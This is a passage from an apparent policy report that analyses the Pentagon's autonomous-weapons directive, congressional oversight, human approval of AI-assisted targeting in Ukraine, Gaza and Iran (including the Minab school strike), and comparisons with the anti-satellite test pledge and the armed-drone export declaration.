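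The need for drone defence is a reason to move faster in general, but it does little to justify loosening senior review, because the directive already exempts many supervised defensive weapons from that review. CSIS analysts similarly want the military to start trying out autonomy in exercises now, since Russia is learning from its V2U attack drone in Ukraine, but the directive doesn't restrict experiments before formal development. There is also no public example of senior review delaying a useful weapon. Examples may exist in classified records, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes how little the Pentagon has disclosed about applying the directive. Without such examples, the case for speed supports faster reviews and more testing staff at least as well as it supports fewer reviews.

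Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months, which is a better reason to revisit the text often. Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, was fairly relaxed about another revision. He said his version could adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by passing a law on human decisions to use force.

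#### What should count as an autonomous weapon

CSIS wants the directive to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its analysts would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that directs one. A program that assigned targets to a hundred simple drones and ordered them to attack would meet this definition, even if none of the drones could choose a target alone. A program that only ranks buildings for a commander would still fall outside it, because a person selects the target. The analysts also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include much more than their own definition does.

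The Just Security article recommends smaller changes. The Pentagon would keep its main categories, explain how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group", and state where AI agents that plan operations belong. A tighter definition would help settle whether a commander who approved a tank formation as a target is responsible if a drone swarm hunts down the formation's scattered members and breaks the law of war. The article also argues that governments that can't agree internally on what an autonomous weapon is will struggle to agree on rules with others.

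The smaller changes would be easier to reconcile with the definition that has already spread. Because the UN expert group's definition is so close to the current directive's, a very different American definition could leave US diplomats discussing one category of weapon in Geneva while Pentagon lawyers reviewed another. The CSIS proposal might still find support abroad, because the UN definition already includes "technological components" that operate together with a weapon.

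### How Congress has tied the directive down

Congress has never enacted the directive as law, but it has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, to make the Pentagon report on it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
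|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including those with waivers | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

Under these laws, the committees learn of changes but cannot veto them. The Pentagon could abolish senior review and wait almost a month to explain the change to Congress. Still, officials who must give reasons may be more careful about what they remove, and lawmakers who learn of a change can respond in the next defence act.

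The waiver notices must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. If a committee releases a notice, it could eventually give outsiders a documented case of how the directive works. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has to state how long it expects a waiver to last but doesn't have to send another notice if it extends the waiver. They want Congress to require updates on extensions and on waivers with no end date.

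### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defence bill late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump signed the memorandum the next day. The Senate committee finished its version six days after the House committee. The two versions would affect the directive in different ways.

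| | House committee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The Pentagon updates its policy within a year of enactment | The law sets many of the rules itself |
| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to supervise and intervene |
| Review process | More discretion for the Pentagon | Writes the existing process into law |
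| AI used in planning | The policy must cover systems that recommend targets or influence plans | Planning attacks with AI requires appropriate human judgment |

The House text would close a large gap in the directive. It covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A headquarters program that ranks buildings for attack would therefore be covered. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but worried that officials would be slow to relax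 the controls as the technology improved.

The Senate text goes further on weapons. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. The text also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It lists the controls a weapon must have but leaves open how much human judgment is enough for a particular attack, so NOTUS is only partly fair in objecting that the text never explains what human judgment would look like.

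The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work under realistic conditions. But Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the same year. The Senate text also doesn't address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive, which could matter more in a war than the rest of the review process.

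Most of the Senate's language comes from a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the draft, so it had some support from both parties. Three other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, introduced their own bills. Gillibrand's would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, a ban the committee did not adopt.

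#### Where the bill stands

The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has called the bill "almost done". The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, refers to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, not as a public law. It is unclear whether the two chambers have agreed on a final text since October. The June texts show what each committee wanted, but the final wording could differ a great deal.

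If the Senate's version became law, the Pentagon could still rewrite the directive but could no longer drop the review process on its own. Foreign governments would then have a more stable model to follow. But Congress might lock in rules that soon become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after a year or two, which would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

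The Pentagon may not wait for Congress on every question. The new command needs legislation to become a full combatant command, but if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo quoted by Vincent.

### What allies and companies do when the source moves

Allies have had little to respond to without a new American text. In Geneva in September, France and Britain took positions on the mandate for further talks, not on the rewrite. The memorandum requires the State Department to develop a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI, but it contains no instruction to consult them about the directive.

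The rules that have already spread differ in how closely they depend on Washington.

| Text | Its link to American rules | Likely effect of a new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's guideline | Test questions based on Pentagon guidance, and use of Pentagon software tools | The questions stay, but the tools may go out of date |
| NATO's principles | Wording very close to the Pentagon's AI principles | None, unless the allies agree to change them |
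| Australia's policy | Implements the Political Declaration | None directly |
| UN expert group's report | A definition close to the directive's | None on the agreed text |
| OpenAI's contract | A dated reference for testing, and an undated one for human control | Testing duties probably stay, but the rule on human control may change |

Most of these texts would survive even if the Pentagon cancelled the directive. A rule copied into another document no longer depends on its source, so it stays there until someone decides to remove it. Only OpenAI's undated clause might change automatically.

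Whether officials continue to apply a copied rule probably depends on why they adopted it. A ministry that learned from experience that a test catches faults has a reason to keep testing, while one that copied the Pentagon for prestige may copy the new version too. Competition could also weaken the rules, because arms makers in allied countries would have grounds to ask for lighter tests if their American rivals no longer faced strict ones. Companies that accepted a term under pressure will probably follow the Pentagon's new demands, especially now that repeatedly resisting can lose them their contracts.

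An ally's rule can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. If the Pentagon relaxed its standards and American suppliers redesigned their targeting software to match, allied commanders who used that software might follow the new standard. Britain's checks on foreign AI give it some protection against this.

### How to tell whether the norm has outgrown its author

Once the United States had joined the Hague Conventions that grew out of the Lieber Code, it could no longer release itself from the shared rules by changing its own army's orders.

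For autonomous weapons, the best evidence would be an ally holding the United States to the older standard. A host government might refuse to let an American drone operate from its territory until it had seen the kind of test results the 2023 directive requires. Gallego's question about basing rights suggests that such a refusal could cause real problems for the Pentagon. A refusal would be much better evidence than a speech in favour of human judgment, because the ally would be risking a quarrel with its most important partner.

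If the Pentagon dropped senior review and then sent officials to justify the decision to NATO, that would suggest it recognised that others expected the review and that it no longer fully controlled that expectation. Briefings to Congress that are required by law would not be evidence of this, because the Pentagon has to give them anyway.

It would also help to see which text later adopters copy. If a ministry writing its first policy in 2028 chose the 2023 wording over a newer American text, it would be following the rule for its own sake. If it copied the newer text, even a stricter one, American influence would clearly continue, but the norm would still depend on what the United States wrote.

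If several allies loosened their rules after an American rewrite, that would instead suggest they were following the United States, though not conclusively. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have given every defense ministry its own reasons to want autonomous weapons sooner, so several could relax their rules at about the same time without copying anyone. Borrowed wording would again be better evidence than timing, as would an ally's records showing that its officials had kept a test until the Pentagon abandoned it.

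## Whether conduct follows the written rules

A defence ministry can keep a rule on paper for years without changing how it builds or uses its weapons. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that what armed forces do with their weapons can also shape the rules, sometimes before any diplomat has proposed one.

### Norms that come from practice

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that standard accounts of norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, focus on public debate. They argue that norms also form while engineers design and test weapons and soldiers train with them.

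Fundamental norms, such as respect for human rights, concern what is morally right, while procedural norms, such as efficiency, concern what works in a particular organisation. A procedure can also settle what a principle means, although scholars usually treat procedures as ways of carrying principles out. For example, most navies might let a computer choose which incoming missile to shoot first while a sailor watches with a cancel button. Diplomats who later agree that weapons need "human control" may then assume that this arrangement is enough.

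Governments broadly agree that people must keep control over the use of force, but not on how good that control has to be. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) thinks decades of practice have made a reduced form of control seem appropriate, without anyone intending it.

The theory predicts that critics will accept weapons that have been in service for a long time, and this may have happened even among campaigners. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", noting that both fire at munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and that a person can override them. Those are good reasons, so the campaign may simply have judged the two systems fairly.

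The theory that an unspoken norm permits loose supervision of weapons is hard to test. Finnemore and Sikkink detect a norm by the disapproval and excuses that follow when somebody breaks it. This norm would produce neither, because nobody has to apologise for supervising a weapon more closely than others do. Navies may also supervise weapons in similar ways simply because fast missiles leave them all only a few seconds to react. The theory is more useful as a warning about how governments will interpret vague words than as proof that a new norm exists.

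### Air defence crews with seconds to decide

Bode and Tom Watts looked for evidence in air defence, where automation is oldest. At least 89 militaries have automated air defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 of these systems: eleven short-range ones like the Phalanx, eleven that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. The pair couldn't observe crews at work, so they measured human control indirectly, by how long a system in automatic mode takes to engage a target after detecting it and how many targets it can track and engage at once. They also traced each system's upgrades.

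Five short-range air defence systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's long-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. A supervisor can usually abort an attack, but must notice a mistake, understand it and act within that time. Successive upgrades have turned crews from active controllers into passive supervisors, who may have little to do for hours and then have to judge a complicated situation almost instantly.

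Bode and Watts also examined disasters involving four kinds of system. Crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020, and American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bode says problems between operators and their machines contributed to these failures. But Bode and Watts chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often crews supervise such systems badly.

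The six-second figure describes a machine in one mode, not the time a real crew spent on a decision. Much of the catalogue comes from manufacturers' marketing, official factsheets and the press. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders don't know how often crews use the automatic mode.

Researchers also disagree about when control takes place. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that Directive 3000.09 concentrates on a weapon's design, with direct control as a fallback. Horowitz likewise finds human judgment in the decision to switch the Phalanx to automatic, before any particular shot. On this view, a six-second response breaks no rule. Bode and Watts mostly found a gap between practice and the campaigners' standard, and their findings are much weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon follows its own rules.

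### Loitering munitions and the unused setting

Loitering munitions search for targets, while air defence guns mostly stay near what they protect. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers usually promise that an operator must authorise each strike, and can watch through a data link and call off the attack.

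Bode thinks most of these weapons could nevertheless attack without authorisation. If so, the promise of a human in the loop depends partly on a setting that soldiers could change under pressure. Time and distance also weaken control. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the operator may not know at launch exactly what the drone will hit.

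The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is to establish what happened. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it the year before to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions. STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement is good evidence that the drone had an autonomous mode, but not that anyone used that mode in Libya.

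Bode and Watts urge states to keep and strengthen the "current standard" of direct human assessment of individual targets in real time. This recommendation complicates their thesis, because if that is the current standard, practice has not yet made it normal to leave the operator out. They worry that an operator may approve every strike while understanding little about the targets.

### Human approval in three recent wars

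#### Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use loitering munitions. If the manufacturers' descriptions are accurate, operators normally approve strikes. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 models they examined, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Newer drones, such as Russia's V2U, have appeared since.

It is unclear how long operators take to approve an attack. Bode and Watts warn that missing data severely limited what they could learn about the quality of human control, so "approval" might mean a careful look at a video feed or a reflexive tap. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) called the danger behind that strike familiar in semi-autonomous warfare. That is an informed opinion, but it doesn't show how Ukrainian crews approve attacks.

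#### Gaza

In Gaza the main question is about software that recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel. Israeli personnel still decided whether to strike. In the best-known estimate of how long they took, intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Bode cites his article, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024.

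The officers' account is valuable because they said they had done the work themselves. But they were anonymous, and the Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examined targets independently. The twenty-second figure is therefore credible for some approvals, but it is not a measured average for the war.

#### The United States in Iran

The American campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was much faster than earlier ones. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's Claude, combined intelligence and ranked targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven also picked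 the unit best placed to strike and suggested weapons and routes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people made the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). He also said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, which measures the speed of staff work, not how long anyone looked at a target before approving it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, called the time for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

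The first day's pace averaged about one target every 86 seconds. This is not the time spent approving each one, because many teams could work in parallel and analysts had put some sites on target lists years earlier.

#### The school in Minab

One of those sites was next to, or had become, a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. An attack on the first day killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count, though other counts differ somewhat. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows comes from officials talking to reporters.

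According to an account summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Pentagon investigators blamed the US strike on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

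Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. These accounts are compatible, since a reviewer who sees only an old file has little reason to question a recommendation based on the same file, however long the review takes.

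If a person did approve the strike, Cooper's assurance was true, but human approval didn't protect the school. Similarly, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The strike probably didn't violate Directive 3000.09, which most likely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. Minab is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can follow the directive and still make the kind of mistake that human judgment is supposed to prevent, but not that the Pentagon ignores the directive.

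### Looking for a weapon that a rule changed

No public record shows that the Pentagon's senior review led anyone to redesign, delay or abandon a weapon. Legal reviews provide better examples, such as the safety distances that Belgian reviewers recommended for non-lethal projectiles. That advice concerned how soldiers use an ordinary weapon and did not involve AI.

The directive may change conduct without ever producing a refusal. A company that wants to avoid senior review can design a weapon so that an operator makes the final decision, as one does with Anduril's Altius drone. If the directive were the reason for that design, it would have changed the company's conduct. But customers may want an operator there anyway, and we can't tell from a public description of the drone which reason mattered.

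After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If the report is right, conduct changed because of a disaster, not because of a rule written beforehand. Only evidence from later operations could show whether the new checks catch outdated files.

### Restraint at the margin, or cover for what was coming anyway

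Defenders of written procedures can argue that the public does not see the procedures' best results. An engineer who expects a review might add a time limit to a drone before anyone asks for one. A programme office might drop a weak proposal after a lawyer's warning, as Dutch officials say happens before some formal refusals. Governments also act as though wording matters. American diplomats, for example, worked to remove "traceable" and "reliable" from the UN expert group's report.

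The diplomats' effort is better evidence that international texts restrain armies than that internal ones do, since the Pentagon can waive its own rules.

Critics think the procedures mainly make existing plans respectable. The directive's exemptions fit this reading well, since they cover the kind of supervised defensive guns that navies already had. So does the American objection that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing weapons have. When members of Congress worried about AI in Iran, officials could say that a human made the final decision without saying how much that person knew.

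Concern about Maven's use also seems to have done little to slow its growth. Hudson points out that the Pentagon made it a formal programme in March, while the Minab inquiry was still open. By September it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). But an army could reasonably expand a useful system while fixing its faults, and Maven does many jobs besides choosing targets.

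Both readings could be right about different systems. Senior review may well discourage a service from proposing an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, because three senior officials have to approve it. The directive requires no equivalent review for targeting software, so how militaries use it has had more room to set the standard. The evidence from Iran and Gaza fits Bode's account of norms better than it fits the claim that directives restrain armies. That evidence doesn't show that senior review fails for the weapons it covers.

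### What secrecy hides

Secrecy makes it hard to prove either that reviewers catch dangerous weapons or that they approve everything. Officials who know of a dangerous drone that reviewers sent back usually can't describe it, and critics can't see the review files.

Missing records can make it as hard to check conduct against the rules as classified ones do. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Yet a spokesperson told Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a particular strike. If that is true, even officials with full clearance could not compare the mistakes in AI-assisted strikes with those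 in other strikes.

Investigations can also delay disclosure. In March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's possible role at Minab because its inquiry was pending, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were demanding the findings in July.

The information that becomes public is also lopsided. Journalists can document a destroyed school through ruins, witnesses and satellite pictures, but they have nothing to find when a careful reviewer cancels a strike. The public record will tend to make human review look worse than it is. The Pentagon could correct this by publishing examples of cancelled strikes or rejected designs with the sensitive details removed. Until it does, outsiders have no good reason to assume that there are many such cases.

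### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Some records would help much more than another statement of principle, and most would not reveal how a weapon works.

| Observation | If rules restrain | If rules mainly legitimise |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review counts | Some refusals, redesigns and withdrawn proposals | Nearly every proposal passes unchanged |
| Dates of design changes | Engineers add limits after a reviewer's objection | Reviewers approve limits that the design already had |
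| Logs of targeting decisions | People reject faulty recommendations, even when busy | Approval rates stay near 100 percent, including for faulty recommendations |
| Incident records | Similar mistakes become rarer after a procedure changes | The procedure changes but the mistakes continue |
| Effects of loosening a rule | Services soon field weapons that they had held back | Little changes, because the rule was not stopping anything |

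None of these is decisive alone. Review counts, for example, would mislead if they left out withdrawn proposals. The waiver notices that Congress now requires may be especially informative. If the Deputy Secretary waives senior review because it would take too long, the review must have been capable of causing delay. A notice of an exception could therefore also be evidence that the review requirement restrains conduct.

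Incident records depend on somebody looking for mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would give the military and Congress test results to compare with later performance.

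An exercise could answer part of the question without exposing any real operation. Planners could put outdated entries, such as a barracks that has since become a school, into a simulated target list and give reviewers the same time and software they would have in a war. The share of outdated entries the reviewers caught would directly measure how well human approval screens out such errors.

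## Two comparable cases: anti-satellite tests and armed drone exports

The United States has tried to turn its own rules into international ones without a treaty on two subjects outside AI, anti-satellite tests and armed drone exports. Governments have had years to respond to both initiatives, and the results have been quite different. Anti-satellite tests are much easier to check than decisions inside a defence ministry, because other countries can count the debris when a missile destroys a satellite.

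### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent weapon flies from Earth to its target without first entering orbit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), no other country had made this commitment, and the United States wanted it to become an international norm. The pledge came out of internal work. Harris had asked the National Security Council's staff the previous December to develop proposals with the Pentagon and the State Department.

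The immediate reason was debris. In November 2021 Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, creating about 1,500 trackable pieces. Seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

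The pledge covers little else. A country that has made it can still fire an anti-satellite missile at an empty point in space, as Russia did several times before 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the wording would not entirely rule out developing such a weapon. The pledge also leaves out jammers, lasers, cyberattacks and weapons fired from other satellites. It applies only to tests, so it does not limit what a country may do in a war.

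#### Who followed

Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia made the same commitment within months. France became the ninth country to follow, about a week before the UN vote, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The Netherlands, Austria and Italy brought the total to 13, including the United States, in early 2023, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* reports. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* later counted 34 countries besides the United States. In October 2026, the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* still put the number at about three dozen, so few countries seem to have joined recently.

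The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) records that a resolution calling on all states not to conduct these tests passed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. More than a hundred of the governments that voted for it have not made the pledge. Via Satellite (2022) lists the nine opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States supported the resolution; China and Russia opposed it, and India abstained.

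#### What has happened since

There has been no public report of another destructive test of this kind since Russia's, but this is weak evidence that the pledge is working, because these tests were already rare. After the United States destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, no country did so again until India did in 2019. That eleven-year gap, which came before the pledge existed, was longer than the five years since Russia's test.

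The United States appears to have kept its pledge, though it has largely stopped promoting it. In a statement for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) argued for non-binding measures in space but did not mention the one it had already adopted. According to the Lowy Institute's article, seven proposals that American diplomats made in July 2026 also left it out. The pledge isn't law. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions in 2022 that supported the UN vote, but both lapsed. Congress went further in 1985, when it barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow also held off.

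Military competition has continued with weapons that the pledge does not cover. In October 2026, China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). A month earlier, the United States had announced that it had weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026).

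Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said China had tried to hide its test behind the launch of a surface-to-air missile. China says it opposes weapons in space, so it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, which would suggest that some norm exists. But armed forces also hide tests to keep their capabilities secret. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States and its allies had long restricted their own space weapons in the hope that others would do the same. By his account, this example had not worked, and after decades of Chinese tests he thought it would be "irresponsible" to continue the restrictions.

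### The declaration on armed drones

In February 2015 the United States adopted a new export policy for military drones and said it would work with other countries on international standards. The policy was classified, so other governments could read only a summary. On 5 October 2016 the State Department published a one-page joint declaration with 44 countries. Its five principles followed those of the American policy. The declaration had 48 signatories by the end of the month, according to *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016), and later had 53.

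The principles were so general that a seller could comply with them without turning down any customer. Signatories agreed that international law applies to armed drones, that exports should follow existing arms control norms, and that governments should be open about their sales, including by reporting them "where appropriate". Army Times' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration* reports that the text also protected each country's right to produce and export drones.

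Several of the most important suppliers still did not sign the declaration. AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) names Israel, Russia, China and India among them. France and Brazil did not sign either, according to VOA, and Türkiye, now a major exporter, was not among the first signatories. Jensen lists seven countries besides the United States that had used armed drones by then: Britain, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan and Türkiye. Of these seven, only Britain was an original signatory.

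#### The standards that were supposed to follow

The State Department called the declaration a first step, and signatories planned to start work on detailed standards in spring 2017. After Donald Trump won the presidential election, they postponed a key meeting until the summer so that the new administration could decide what it wanted, according to Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones* (2017). A small group led by the United States eventually began drafting. In September 2017, 18 organisations and a British parliamentary group warned in Amnesty International's *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use* that the standards might be too low. They wanted human rights assessments of each buyer and a way to verify compliance. The talks do not seem to have produced agreed standards.

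Critics had predicted failure for opposite reasons. In a statement that Jensen quotes, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center said the declaration didn't set a high enough bar. An article in Lawfare argued that it would do little to limit the spread of armed drones but might hurt American exports and, as a result, US foreign policy. These objections are compatible, because a vague declaration can be too weak to stop China from selling drones but still give American officials a reason to delay a sale.

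#### What happened to exports

Until 2017 the United States had sold armed drones, or drones that could carry weapons, to only five countries, all of them European allies, according to the Stimson Center. It then loosened its own rules three times:

- In 2018 it let companies negotiate drone sales directly with foreign buyers, and made closer monitoring of how buyers used the drones optional. Until then, that monitoring had been compulsory, as the Stimson Center explains.
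- In 2020 it reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries, so that it no longer had to presume against selling large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.
- In 2025 it reinterpreted the regime again. The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

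Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the 2020 change. The declaration was of little help to them. They could have argued that weakening the regime was inconsistent with existing arms control norms, but American officials could have replied that they were still applying the regime as they understood it.

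Sales of armed drones have grown considerably since 2016, and the Washington Institute links the changes in American export policy to competition with China. Most of the main suppliers never signed the declaration, so it would be unfair to blame it for that growth. But it evidently did not stop the United States, which wrote it, from selling more freely.

### Five points of comparison

| | Anti-satellite pledge | Drone declaration | Directive 3000.09 |
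|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is the rule? | It forbids one kind of test | It sets out general principles | It is exact about who approves a weapon, but loose about human judgment |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, from the debris | They can see many sales, but can rarely show that one breaks the rule | Hardly ever, since reviews and software are secret |
| What does compliance cost? | Little for the United States, and almost nothing for most others | Little as written, but strict standards could cost exporters sales | Time and test evidence for some weapons, and nothing for countries without them |
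| Did rivals join? | China and Russia voted against it | China and Russia stayed out | Neither is known to have copied senior review |
| Has the author kept to it? | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | It loosened the policy behind the declaration | Unclear, and an update is overdue |

The number of signatures is a poor guide to what happened next. More countries joined the drone declaration than the anti-satellite pledge, probably because it committed them to less. This is a reason for caution about the 58 endorsements of the Political Declaration, which is also general and has no inspectors.

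A change of president tested both initiatives. Trump took office three months after the United States published the drone declaration, and again less than three years after Harris announced the pledge. The drone talks slowed almost immediately, while the pledge is still in place after nearly two years under an administration that says little about it. Incentives may explain much of the difference, since American drone makers stood to gain orders from looser rules, but nobody in Washington had much to gain from destroying another satellite in a test.

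The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains why a country gives up so little by making the pledge. Missile defence interceptors use nearly the same technology as anti-satellite missiles, and a satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path. A country with capable interceptors can therefore keep much of the ability to attack satellites without destroying one in a test. A military planner might object that a weapon is hard to trust until somebody has tested it on a real target. That objection would be stronger in a country that has few other ways to test.

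The directive resembles the pledge in that its review procedure is precise and the Pentagon can follow it in peacetime without losing much, especially as the rules exempt many defensive weapons. In a long war, following it could give rivals an advantage, as the drone rules did, because a rival that skipped the reviews might field useful weapons sooner. Russia's and China's refusal to adopt senior review would then matter much more than their votes on anti-satellite tests have.

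Compliance with the directive is harder for outsiders to observe than an anti-satellite test or a drone export. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one whose operator chose the target, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. Even with a perfectly precise rule about human judgment, outsiders could check compliance only through records that the military agreed to release.

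### What two cases can show

The anti-satellite test pledge shows that a country can keep a rule for several years after its main rivals have rejected it. The declaration on armed drone exports shows that several dozen signatures do not guarantee detailed standards, or even continued interest from the government that collected them.

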